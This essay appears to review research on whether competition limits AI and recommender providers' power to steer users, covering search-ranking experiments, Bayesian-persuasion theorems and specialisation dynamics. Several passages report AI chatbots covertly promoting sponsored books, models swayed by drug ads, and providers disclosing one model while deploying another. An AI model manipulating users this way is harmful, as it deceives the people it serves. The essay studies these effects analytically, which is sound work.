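where L is the largest change in the videos, on whatever scale the investigator has chosen, that a dollar of effort can produce. The 2 is there because a creator may already have moved $10 worth in one direction and could move $10 worth in another. If the alternative is just as good, Δγ is zero and so is the platform's power, even if it has no direct competitor.

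When Δγ is positive, a monopoly has a reason to use it. In a one-dimensional version of the model, a platform that only learned would accept creators who were more likely than not to be suitable. A platform that also accounted for their response would raise the threshold for acceptance by exactly Δγ. Some creators would then spend as much to get the recommendation as they gained from it.

With two competing firms, power can fall to zero. Each firm sets a threshold for accepting people, and people go to the firm with the lower threshold because it gives them the better deal. A firm gains from accepting suitable people and loses from accepting unsuitable ones, so there is a lowest threshold it can set without making a loss. If both firms are above that level, either can take the whole market by going slightly lower, so they undercut each other until they reach it. Neither can then change anyone's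 behaviour, because a firm that raised its threshold would lose its users to its rival, and one that lowered it would make a loss, which the model rules out. Bertrand's classic account of price competition uses the same reasoning to show that two sellers of identical goods are enough to drive the price down to cost.

People still adapt to the common threshold, so zero power doesn't mean zero influence. It means that neither firm can change the influence alone.

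Personalisation, by contrast, strengthens a platform's power. A single threshold has little effect on people who are far above it or too far below to reach it. A platform that can set a separate threshold for each person can demand as much as each will bear, and Hardt and colleagues proved that its power then reaches the maximum their model allows. By analogy, an assistant that remembers its users could push each of them almost to the point of leaving.

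*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion for markets with several providers. In its model, providers that personalise compete for each user separately, and every user does about as well as with a fully aligned model that has only the information that all the providers have. This requires, roughly, that some weighted mix of the providers' interests matches each user's own. Under the same condition, providers that must offer everyone the same model may tell users nothing useful. Personalisation thus gives a provider more power over users who have no alternative, but when there are rivals, it may also help them win users over. In the paper's model, users know what each provider offers them and choose the best.

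### Whether users know what they are choosing

Both the two-firm result and the argument about personalisation fail if people can't tell which provider treats them better. Web search is a good test, because trying another search engine is free. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) paid some Google users to try Bing. These users came to think better of Bing, and many preferred to keep using it. When the researchers made Bing the default for other Google users, many never switched back, apparently because they weren't paying attention. Asking people to choose a search engine barely raised Bing's share. The researchers estimate that this share would double without mistaken beliefs, inattention and switching costs. Because so many people misjudge a free alternative, web search doesn't fit the two-firm model well, since that model treats providers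 as perfect substitutes.

Influence in conversation may be even harder to judge. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with a search page that ranked those books higher, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them. Only 22% of that chatbot's users noticed any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing, the rate fell to 40.7%, but only 15% noticed bias. When the sponsored books were labelled and people were warned in advance, the rate was 55.5%, not a statistically significant drop from 61.2%.

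The chatbots ran on five leading models from different companies, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between them. All five had the same instructions, so the experiment can't show whether real providers would choose to promote products this way. But if several did, most users would have no reason to leave, and those who left might find the same promotion at another provider.

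In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026), Zheng, Hong and colleagues model such a market, with a personal assistant that collects recommendations from several platforms and picks one for its user. Platforms can exaggerate how well their items match the request, and the user learns an item's true value only after consuming it. If the assistant keeps no record of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform makes the highest possible claim. The assistant then chooses at random, and the user gets the average of what the platforms offer, which can be worse than staying with one good platform.

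Keeping a record of each platform's honesty helps users, but the number of interactions needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose a user's old platform delivers a value of 0.5, one new platform delivers 1, and eighteen others deliver nothing, while all twenty claim to deliver 1. Zheng and colleagues' formula limits the user's average over the first ten choices to at most 0.15. In a simulation based on Amazon data, users with such records still did worse on average than on their original platform, though they did better in a fully synthetic market. More competition can therefore leave users worse off for a while, because they have to learn about more providers from the same amount of experience.

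The standard theory of performative prediction leaves out this problem because it assumes users respond to the model the provider actually uses. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) drops that assumption and lets a firm disclose one model while using another. Users who respond to the disclosed model can't punish steering by the real one, so a provider can look like a perfect substitute for its rivals without being one.

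### Measurements on real platforms

The definition of performative power doesn't include prices, market shares or the number of competitors, so one can measure P without first defining the market. Because P is the effect of the most powerful change available, the measured effect of any single change gives a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues calculated a lower bound from an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21% increase over the click rate in the second position, so P was at least 0.0048.

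In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) gave 85 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and recorded about 57,000 clicks over five months, nearly all on Google. When the first result swapped places with the second, its share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. When it swapped with the third, it lost more than half its clicks. On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, about 3% of the total, the combination of advertisements, the box and a one-place demotion cut the first result's clicks by 66%.

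The first result got the most clicks under every arrangement. Each ranking was therefore close to performatively stable, and an engine that retrained on the clicks would tend to confirm its starting order. Google's order still contained real information, since its first choice drew more clicks in the top position than the other results did when they were moved there. The clicks reflected both learning and influence, as the theory predicts.

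The study grew out of the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service, which ended in a fine of €2.42 billion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner used the results to estimate how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google could influence. They assumed that 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and that demotion and added boxes would cut those clicks by 0.8 × 66%. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate of about 30%.

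These are lower bounds for small changes that users apparently didn't notice. They depend on the assumption that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect how a person behaves on the next. The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted directly, although the Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place demotion in Britain.

The results for Bing bear more directly on competition. Position seemed to have an even larger effect on Bing than on Google, though the estimate is rough because only 1% of the clicks came from Bing. Bing's small market share limits how many people it can influence, but it doesn't seem to make its users any harder to influence. This is what one would expect if each firm is a monopoly over its own audience.

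Search has also changed since the experiment ended in January 2024. Google now puts an AI-generated summary at the top of many results pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that people click on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits, and that such pages have fewer clicks and more abandoned browsing sessions. When people read the answer and leave, measuring clicks misses much of the influence the search engine may have had.

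A provider also doesn't always know which way its attempts to steer users will push them. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that sent users reminders to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. According to Luo, the campaign revealed demand for the promoted videos that the recommender hadn't detected, and the recommender then learned to supply more of them. A measurement that ended with the campaign would have missed the later effects.

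### Measurements for chatbots

No one appears to have measured performative power for an AI assistant in everyday use. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes closest. In one group, the chatbot listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, and 26.8% of participants chose one. That share rose to 61.2% with a chatbot that had the same interface but was instructed to persuade, so the instruction accounts for about 34 percentage points. This is a lower bound on a provider's power over this one choice. But the participants had little at stake and no second chatbot to consult, so the estimate describes users without an outside option.

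Studies of belief are harder to convert into a value of P. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people's stated beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points after a conversation with GPT-4o and 15.8 after one with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those figures count movement in either direction and include changes that would have happened without the chatbot, since people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) controls for this by comparing people who talk to a model with people who read the same kind of material on static cards. But P concerns the difference between two models that a provider could release, which a comparison with cards doesn't measure.

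*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined records of real conversations and found that ChatGPT tried to direct the conversation through follow-up suggestions with a growing share of participants, especially after the release of GPT-4o, and that more participants followed the suggestions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that, among real conversations users had submitted as feedback, those with the potential to disempower users became more common over time. It warns that the trend could reflect a change in who sends feedback or in how much people trust AI, and that the data can't tie it to any model version.

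Providers could do much better, because they already run randomised tests on live users. They would have to record what users go on to believe or do, as well as whether they return. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a bias they would also have to allow for. A new model tested on a small share of users runs in conditions that the old model has shaped, so the test may misjudge what would happen if everyone used the new one. Outside researchers with access to logs might use the randomness in chatbots' answers, and *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) develops methods for doing so.

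One such measurement would show how much power a provider has, but not whether competition has reduced it. To test that, researchers would need to measure the same provider before and after a rival entered the market, or compare its effect on people who use only its assistant with its effect on similar people who also use another.

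## The view that rival providers' biases cancel out

Even a provider with a lot of power over its users may gain nothing by steering them if its rivals want to steer them somewhere else. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that when providers' interests conflict in the right way, competition can serve a user about as well as a provider with exactly the user's goals would, even if none of the competing providers is aligned with the user.

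### The game

The theory extends Bayesian persuasion, the economics of how an informed party decides what to reveal to someone who has to act. Events happen in this order:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model will reply at any point in any conversation. Releasing a model with fixed weights is a commitment of this kind.
2. The user learns all the rules and decides how to question the models.
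3. A case comes up, such as a patient. The user and the models each see some of the facts.
4. The user talks to each model separately for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The user weighs up the answers and acts. Everyone's payoff depends on that action and on the true facts.

In this game, a provider steers the user by choosing what to reveal and what to withhold. It cares about what the user does but earns nothing when the user chooses it over other providers.

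Write u(a, y) for the value to the user of action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for its value to provider i. The theory requires non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to one, and a constant c, such that

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

In words, some weighted average of the providers' interests must match the user's to within ε. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to the value of every outcome changes nobody's preferences. Nobody has to know the weights, as long as they exist.

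### Two drug makers

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B. The right drug is worth 0.4 to everyone and the wrong one is worth nothing, and each company gets another 0.6 whenever the doctor prescribes its drug.

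| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Maker A | Maker B | Makers' average | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| A | B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

In every row, the makers' average is the doctor's value plus 0.3, because one of the two makers gets the 0.6 bonus whatever the doctor does. The condition therefore holds with ε = 0, even though each maker would like to sell its own drug to every patient.

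Now suppose that 60% of patients need A, and that the models can identify them. If maker A had the only model, it would reveal nothing, because an uninformed doctor prescribes A to everyone. The doctor would get 0.24 on average, compared with 0.4 for always choosing correctly. When maker B enters, it can raise its payoff from 0.24 to 0.64 by telling the doctor what each patient needs. Maker A's payoff then falls from 0.84 to 0.76. The two makers gain 0.16 on average, the same amount as the doctor.

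In the proof, if the user could do better with honest advice, the providers' weighted average payoff would also rise, so at least one provider would gain by giving that advice. So no equilibrium leaves the user badly informed. When the match between that average and the user's payoff is imperfect, the user still gets at least U* − 2ε, where U* is what a perfectly aligned model would deliver.

The biases cancel only if every relevant maker has a model. If a third drug's maker has none, the other two makers' biases both count against that drug. In the example, ε becomes 0.15, and the doctor's guaranteed payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The makers must also care at least a little about whether the treatment works. Otherwise no average of their interests would depend on what the patient needs.

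Advertising could also stop rival providers' biases from cancelling out. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), the increase was more than 20 points for Google's models and between 3 and 18 for OpenAI's, with no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced models. The answers stayed within medical guidelines, and only about 30% mentioned the advertisement. These biases would oppose one another if rival drug makers each sponsored a different assistant, but would favour the same company's drugs if one maker advertised on all of them.

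### A bias that every provider shares

Suppose models can correctly predict whether a user would benefit from continuing a conversation, and the user can't. The right choice is worth 0.4 to everyone, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. Every provider also gets 0.6 if the user continues, perhaps because heavy use builds a habit that benefits the whole industry.

Whatever the weights, the providers' average now contains an extra 0.6 for continuing and nothing extra for stopping. The best constant is halfway between, at 0.3, which leaves an ε of 0.3. The guarantee is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which gives the user no protection. Adding more providers with the same bias wouldn't change this.

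There is also an equilibrium in which users do badly. If 60% of users benefit from continuing, all users continue when no provider tells them anything. Each provider gets a payoff of 0.84 by keeping quiet, and any provider that told users the truth would reduce its own payoff to 0.76. Every provider is in the same position as maker A before it had a rival.

In the earlier example of daily requests, providers also gained whenever people used any assistant, yet competition reduced steering because each provider could influence users only a little. Here, no provider wants to inform users, even though a single provider could inform them all.

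One provider without the bias would be enough to restore the guarantee, since all the weight could go on that provider. A provider with the opposite bias could also help. For example, a firm that charges a flat subscription and pays for the computing behind each message may prefer shorter conversations. The shared bias is weaker, too, if each provider gains only when users continue with its own model. With n providers, the average bonus is then 0.6/n, and the guarantee is 0.4 − 0.6/n, or 0.3 with six providers. Much therefore depends on whether providers take engagement from one another or increase the total. (Users' liking for flattery could act as a shared bias in the same way.)

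### What the theorems ask of the user

Collina and colleagues proved three versions of the result, each for a different kind of user.

The most demanding version assumes the user consults every model, asks the best possible questions given all the conversation rules, and draws exactly the right conclusions from the answers. If a single aligned model could have led this user to the best action, the user gets at least U* − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium.

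Another version allows for bounded rationality. The user still consults every model, but simply reports in each round how good each action currently seems. The user then picks an action partly at random, and a parameter λ sets how strongly the choice favours actions that seem better. The user's information and the models' information must also be substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less valuable. For example, a doctor's examination and a scan may both point to the same illness.

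Besides 2ε, this user loses up to log|A|/λ (where |A| is the number of actions) by sometimes choosing worse actions, and a further amount from imperfect estimates. This last loss shrinks with more rounds of conversation but grows quickly with λ. With two actions and payoffs between zero and one, keeping these two additional losses to a total of about 0.13 takes around 10²⁷ rounds under one reasonable choice of settings in the formula. The theorem therefore shows that, in principle, users needn't be perfectly rational, but it guarantees nothing for conversations of realistic length.

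In the remaining version, the user tests the models, as a hospital might before signing a contract, and then uses only the one that gives the best results on average. The guarantee is again U* − 2ε, and it needs no assumption about what each party knows. Any provider that offered the user's ideal model would win the user, and the result would be the same whichever provider did so.

All three versions assume that providers respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. The lawyers' payoffs add up exactly to the judge's, so their biases should cancel if they respond to each other. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because an uninformed judge convicts. The defence lawyer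 describes all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. Half is the most the lawyer can include if the judge is still to acquit everyone described as innocent. The judge's average payoff is then 5/3, the same as from convicting everybody.

A provider that tunes its model with A/B tests could behave like these lawyers. The tests make it respond to its rivals only if the test users also consult those rivals or might switch to them.

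Even providers that respond to one another may not reach an equilibrium. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proved that finding an equilibrium among several persuaders is PPAD-hard, and that computing one persuader's best response to the others is NP-hard. No efficient general method is known for either problem.

### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of models can match a user better than any single model does. For moral judgments, they had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person with common sense, and treated those scores as the user's values. The same model then scored the scenarios under 100 rewordings of the prompt, which stood in for 100 imperfectly aligned providers. For films, the target was the average rating that real people gave each film in the MovieLens dataset, and 100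 versions of a prompt to rate films as a typical viewer stood in for the providers.

The researchers fitted non-negative weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. The best mix had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single model on ETHICS and 75% lower on MovieLens. It included about 18 models on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. They found similar results with prompts for more varied characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher or a fan of action films.

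A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent and centred on the human ratings, averaging 100 models would have removed most of the error. This weakens another of Collina and colleagues' arguments, that the condition will hold if many providers try to be aligned and err in random directions. Real models share many of their errors, and even if their errors were independent, the argument would work only with many providers. For 10 actions and 100 possible states of the world, their formula requires about 530 providers to be 95% sure of an ε of 0.1.

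The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains answers to Pew Research surveys from people and from nine language models. In a sample of 50 respondents from each of four surveys, a weighted mix of models matched a respondent's answers better, on average, than the best single model did. Its error generally fell as the mix included more models.

All these tests measure average error, but ε is the largest error over every action and every set of facts. A mix could match a user on almost every question and still fail on the few where all the providers share an interest.

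To see what happens in equilibrium, Collina and colleagues simulated the trial version of the game with small payoff tables and up to six providers. Each provider started with the rule it would use as a monopoly. Providers the user hadn't chosen then took turns switching to a rule that gave both themselves and the user a higher payoff than the current winner's rule did, until none could find one. The user's payoff sometimes equalled U* − 2ε but never fell below it. In most cases, adding a second provider brought a large improvement. According to the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition did not always help when the condition failed.

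### Many users and one policy

Real providers serve many people with different aims. In their later work on personalisation, Collina and colleagues assume that a provider's payoff is a sum of parts, one for each user's action. For example, a drug maker's payoff may depend on how many prescriptions each doctor writes, and it may value some doctors' prescriptions more than others'. Each user's interests must then match a weighted mix of the providers' parts that concern that user.

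A guessing game with illustrative numbers shows why this condition isn't enough when providers must offer everyone the same model. Two users each try to guess a number from 1 to 20 that the models have access to. A correct guess earns the user 1, a wrong guess 0, and declining to guess 0.1. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 guesses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 declines. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped.

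Without help, a guess is worth only 0.05, so both users decline to guess and each provider gets 2/3. If either provider revealed the number, both users would guess correctly and that provider's payoff would fall to 1/3. Neither provider therefore reveals it, and each user gets 0.1 instead of 1.

With personalised models, provider 1 can tell user 1 the number without telling user 2, which raises provider 1's payoff from 2/3 to 1. Provider 2 has the same reason to tell user 2. Once both do, each user's payoff is 1 and each provider's is 1/3, less than when neither told its user. Collina and colleagues compare this to a classic result in economics, in which firms that can set a separate price for each customer compete prices down to cost.

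A single policy can still serve everyone under a stronger condition. Each provider's payoff must be a weighted mix of the users' interests with no negative weights, and one model must be best for all users, such as one that discloses everything it knows. When Collina and colleagues treated demographic groups in OpinionQA as the users, the error was 30–40% larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one. Adding one user can also break the single-policy guarantee for everyone else, whereas existing users keep their guarantee if models are personalised.

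Some groups were consistently harder to match than others. Very conservative respondents had the largest errors of any political group, so they would have the weakest guarantee.

### What users know and what they want

All these results depend on users knowing how each provider's model behaves. The experiment with sponsored books showed that most people don't notice when a chatbot is promoting something. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the "Sponsored" labels but didn't consider them when judging the chatbot's arguments. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose may work better than labelling products. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its persuasiveness, and 79% of those who saw the disclosure remembered it. But users who know that a model is trying to persuade them still don't know what it leaves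 out.

A trial avoids part of this problem because it tests models by their results, but it can take a long time. In the synthetic market of Zheng and colleagues, users who kept records of platforms' honesty benefited slowly. After 64 choices, the average user was still worse off than with only one platform. After 4,096 choices, the average user was better off by 0.048 on a scale from zero to one, though about a third of users were still worse off at the end. These simulated users also learned the exact value of everything they chose, whereas a doctor often can't tell whether another drug would have worked better. In the advertising test, the biased answers contained no obvious mistakes.

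A trial also covers only the version the user tried, and the next release may behave differently. Collina and colleagues justify assuming commitment on the grounds that training a new model is expensive, but they acknowledge that this assumption becomes less realistic as AI agents remember more and change over time.

The theory also takes users' preferences as fixed, so models in it can change what people believe and do, but not what they want. In the engagement example, suppose months of use lead people to place an extra 0.6 of value on continuing a conversation, as the providers do. Their preferences then match every provider's exactly, ε falls from 0.3 to zero, and keeping everyone talking counts as the ideal outcome. The condition can therefore come to hold because providers have adapted to their users or because users have adapted to their providers, and the theorems apply equally in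 both cases.

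## The view that competition divides users among specialised models

When people can choose between providers, each provider's data depend partly on which people choose it. Some researchers isolate this effect by assuming that a model never changes what people want or do, and that it affects its provider's data only by attracting some users and losing others. Under these assumptions, competition usually sorts people into groups, each served by a provider whose model fits that group. Users get more accurate models on the whole, but each provider learns about only part of the population.

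### How a lone provider loses a minority

With only one provider, people who get poor results can only put up with them or quit. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out what happens when the provider keeps retraining on those who stay. If λₖ people from group k use the service in one round, the number in the next round is

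λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Here Rₖ is the model's average loss on the group, ν(Rₖ) is the fraction of members who stay, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. Fewer people stay when the loss is higher. A shrinking group has less weight in training, so it gets a worse model and shrinks further.

In one of their examples, half the users want a model at −1 and half want one at 1. A user's loss is the squared distance from the model, and the fraction who stay is e^(−loss). A model at 0 gives everyone a loss of 1, and retraining leaves it there as long as the groups are exactly equal in size. But if one group becomes slightly larger, retraining moves the model towards it, more of its members stay, and the imbalance grows by about 10% a round. The only other models that retraining leaves in place fit one group perfectly without regard to the other.

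The same thing happened in a simulation with two groups of 1,000 people and a classifier that was about equally accurate for both at the start. One group lost a few users by chance, and after 500 rounds it had almost vanished from the data.

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to train for the worst case among many possible reweightings of the users. In practice, the provider ignores people whose loss is already low and gives extra weight to those whose loss is high, so it doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. The researchers tested this on autocomplete systems built from tweets in African-American and Standard American English. Crowd workers copied out tweets with the help of one of the systems and said whether they would keep using it. With the remedy, the share who said they would stay rose from 0.7 to 0.85 for the minority dialect and fell slightly for the majority dialect.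 The researchers assigned workers to a dialect regardless of how the workers spoke, and simulated the later rounds from their answers, so the study didn't observe actual minority-dialect speakers leaving a real service.

### How several providers divide the population

In a market, a user who leaves one provider can go to another, which then learns from their data. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) analysed what happens when users and providers both adapt, in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*. In their analysis, neither side looks ahead. Users move towards providers whose models give them a lower loss, and providers retrain to lower the loss on their current users.

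Write gᵢ for group i's share of the population, sᵢⱼ for the fraction of the group's use that goes to provider j, and Rᵢ(θⱼ) for the loss that provider j's model gives the group. The total loss is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ × sᵢⱼ × Rᵢ(θⱼ).

A group can be a section of the population, a single person or a type of task.

Dean and colleagues proved that the total loss never rises. No group's loss goes up when users move between fixed models, and no provider's loss goes up when it retrains on a fixed set of users. The total is the same whether it is summed over groups or providers, so neither step can raise it. Because users here respond only by moving to something better, this holds however strongly they respond, unlike the convergence results that need ρ to be below 1. A group's loss can still rise when its provider retrains to suit other users.

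To see where the process ends, suppose the providers always fit their current users exactly, so that the total loss depends only on how users divide themselves. For any fixed set of models, the total loss is a linear function of the fractions sᵢⱼ. Refitting the models picks the lowest of these linear functions at each point, so the resulting loss is concave, like a dome. It therefore reaches its minimum at a corner, where every group uses just one provider.

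A group that splits between two different models is therefore in an unstable balance. If a few members move to one provider, its model shifts towards the group and attracts more of them, while the other provider's model shifts away. Dean and colleagues simulated three equal groups that each started evenly split between two providers. Three slightly different nudges led to three different divisions of the market, and in each one, no group was still split between providers.

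An exception arises when two providers both offer a group exactly its ideal model, because how the group divides between them then makes no difference. Dean and colleagues call this a balanced equilibrium and show that arbitrarily small changes in what groups want can destroy it. If all groups want the same model, the providers become identical and users have no reason to divide among them. The market may then never settle, because people keep choosing between providers at random.

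The process closely resembles k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data points into k clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Here the points are groups of users and the centres are the providers' models. The method often gets stuck at a poor arrangement, and finding the best one is NP-hard when the points have many dimensions, even with only two clusters. Providers that only fit their models to their current users can get stuck in the same way.

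### A poor outcome that lasts

Suppose three groups make up 40%, 40% and 20% of users. Their ideal models are at 0, 1 and 3.5 on some scale, such as the amount of detail in an answer, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the model they use and their ideal.

| Market | Models | Loss of group at 0 | Loss of group at 1 | Loss of group at 3.5 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.01 | 5.76 | 1.64 |
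| Two providers, first two groups together | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Two providers, last two groups together | 0 and 1.83 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.78 | 0.83 |

Both divisions of the two-provider market are stable. When the last two groups share a provider, its model settles at their weighted average, 1.83. This model doesn't suit the group at 1 very well, but the group stays because its loss would rise from 0.69 to 1 with the other provider's model. The total loss therefore remains about four times as high as it could be.

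The outcome depends on where the providers' models start. If they start at 0 and 2.5, the group at 1 joins the first provider, and the total loss falls to 0.2. If they start at 0 and 1.5, the group joins the second provider, and the total loss never falls below 0.83.

Even the poor outcome has only about half the total loss of a market with one provider. But the group at 1 does best with a single provider, because that provider's compromise suits it. Dean and colleagues similarly found, in a simulation with 50 groups, that total loss fell as the number of providers rose from 2 to 50, but some groups' losses increased.

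In that simulation, new providers appeared when an existing one split into two identical firms, each with half the users. Dean and colleagues proved that such a pair is unstable if any of its users lack their ideal model, and that a small disturbance then leads to a lower total loss. If the provider at 1.83 splits, for example, its two halves can drift to 1 and 3.5, which brings the total loss to zero. An ordinary newcomer has no such guarantee. If its model suits nobody better than the existing ones do, it attracts no users and has nothing to learn from.

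### When users choose well and data are limited

Dean and colleagues assume that a provider can fit its users exactly, however few it has, but dividing users also divides the training data. Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2021) had already simulated this in *Competing AI*. Each provider starts with a little data. Users then arrive one at a time and choose a provider, which adds that user's data to its own and retrains at intervals.

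One setting controls how well users choose a provider. At 0, they choose at random. At 2, they are about 7 times as likely to choose a provider whose prediction is right as one whose prediction is wrong, and at 8, about 3,000 times.

The models specialised more when users were better at choosing between them. On a dataset of hand gestures, four neural networks had similar strengths when users chose at random. When users chose very well, each network became good at one or two of the five gestures and poor at the others. With eight networks predicting people's incomes, one came to specialise in men and another in women. Small differences in the networks' starting data attracted different users, whose data then made the differences larger, so the networks specialised without anyone designing them to.

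As users got better at picking, the typical provider became less accurate on the general population. For linear regression with users who always pick the best provider, Ginart and colleagues proved that the average error of k competing providers can be at least 2k/(k + 1) times a single provider's, or nearly double when k is large. If users pick imperfectly, the guaranteed increase is at most about 0.014%, and less when providers start with more data. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the theorems that the effect is large with ordinary users.

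Users don't experience the average provider, though, because they tend to choose one that is right for them. On the gesture data, with models that copy the answer from the most similar past case, users got the most accurate predictions with 16 providers. A lone provider gave them no choice, and with too many providers, none had enough data to predict well. Ginart and colleagues proved that an intermediate number is best under certain conditions. In their example, where a lone provider is right 90% of the time, the result holds if users are between about two and seven times as likely to choose a right prediction as a wrong one.

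These providers started with very little data, only three examples each for the gestures. AI companies start with enormous general datasets, so their models should specialise less. Specialisation may therefore be stronger in traits that assistants learn mainly from users' ratings, such as tone or how readily they agree, than in general knowledge.

### Loyal users and overspecialised models

People also choose providers out of habit or because they like a brand. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) represent this with a loyalty parameter, τ, in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*. Each user has a favourite provider and goes to it with probability τ, however good its model is. Otherwise, the user goes to the provider whose model gives the lowest loss. Model quality therefore affects fewer choices as τ rises, and none at τ = 1.

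Retraining still settles in this market under the paper's assumptions. But Narang and colleagues measure each model by its full-population loss, the error it would make if everyone used it. They proved that when τ is at least ½, retraining can lead a provider to a model with an arbitrarily high full-population loss, even in a market where some model has a full-population loss arbitrarily close to zero.

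Their proof uses two groups with different favourite providers. Suppose 1% of users want a model at 9, the other 99% want one at −1, and the loss is again the squared distance. A single model at −0.9 would have a full-population loss of 0.99. Retraining instead moves the small group's favourite provider to 9, where its full-population loss is 99. Even users who choose on quality reinforce the split, because each group's favourite provider is also the one that fits it best. A provider that serves a group badly doesn't attract its users, so it never gets the data it needs to serve them better. Narang and colleagues call this the overspecialisation trap.

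In this example, however, every user has a perfect model, so the total loss is zero. Total loss counts each user's loss only with the provider they use, while full-population loss also counts a provider's loss on people who don't use it. A high full-population loss matters when someone wants to switch. Here, any user who switched would go from a loss of 0 to 100.

When τ is below ½, there may be several resting points, and the theorem doesn't apply. The problem still appeared in experiments with τ at 0.3. In one, five providers learned to predict whether people in Alabama had a job, using census records for 38,221 people. The worst provider was right for about 47% of the whole population, compared with 79% for a model trained on everyone. The researchers assigned favourites by clustering people with similar characteristics, which probably makes each provider's loyal users more alike than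 real customers are.

### Querying rivals' models

A provider can escape the trap by learning from its rivals' answers. In Narang and colleagues' method, the provider collects questions typical of the whole population, including people who don't use its model, and sends them to rivals' models. It then trains on the median answer to each question along with its own users' data. For a chatbot, questions are easy to write or collect from public websites, but good answers from people are expensive.

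The provider needs to know which rival models to query. If more than half of all the models are close to the best model for everyone, it can query them all and take the median answer, because a minority of bad answers won't shift the median far. It can do the same with a smaller set of rivals if it knows that most of them are good. If there is a clear market leader, it can query the leader alone. Narang and colleagues give the example of Alpaca, which Stanford trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. If no model is good for everyone, the provider can query each rival only about the kinds of people who prefer that rival, and so combine several specialists into a model that serves the whole population.

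For squared error, and with enough queries, the provider's full-population loss is then at most a constant times

((p + 1)/p) × ε + B.

p is the weight the provider gives to the borrowed answers, ε is the lowest full-population loss any single model could achieve, and B is the error in the borrowed answers. The first term is 2ε when p = 1 and 11ε when p = 0.1, so a provider that mostly ignores the borrowed answers gets a much weaker guarantee.

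In the experiments, a provider that asked each rival about its own users improved as follows when it gave more weight to the answers:

| Task | Without querying | With querying | Model trained on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting employment, accuracy | about 60% | about 78% | about 79% |
| Predicting film ratings, squared error | about 6.2 | about 3.5 | about 2.95 |

The method didn't need many queries. On the employment task, accuracy was about 68% with 5 queries, 78% with 50 and 79% with 100. The method also worked when two providers used it at once, and when a provider sometimes queried the wrong rival.

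The theorems cover only linear models, although a test with small neural networks gave similar results. The provider also collects the answers just once, and Narang and colleagues warn that the process might become unstable if providers kept querying models that were themselves changing. For large language models, training on another model's outputs is a form of distillation, which has led to disputes between AI companies.

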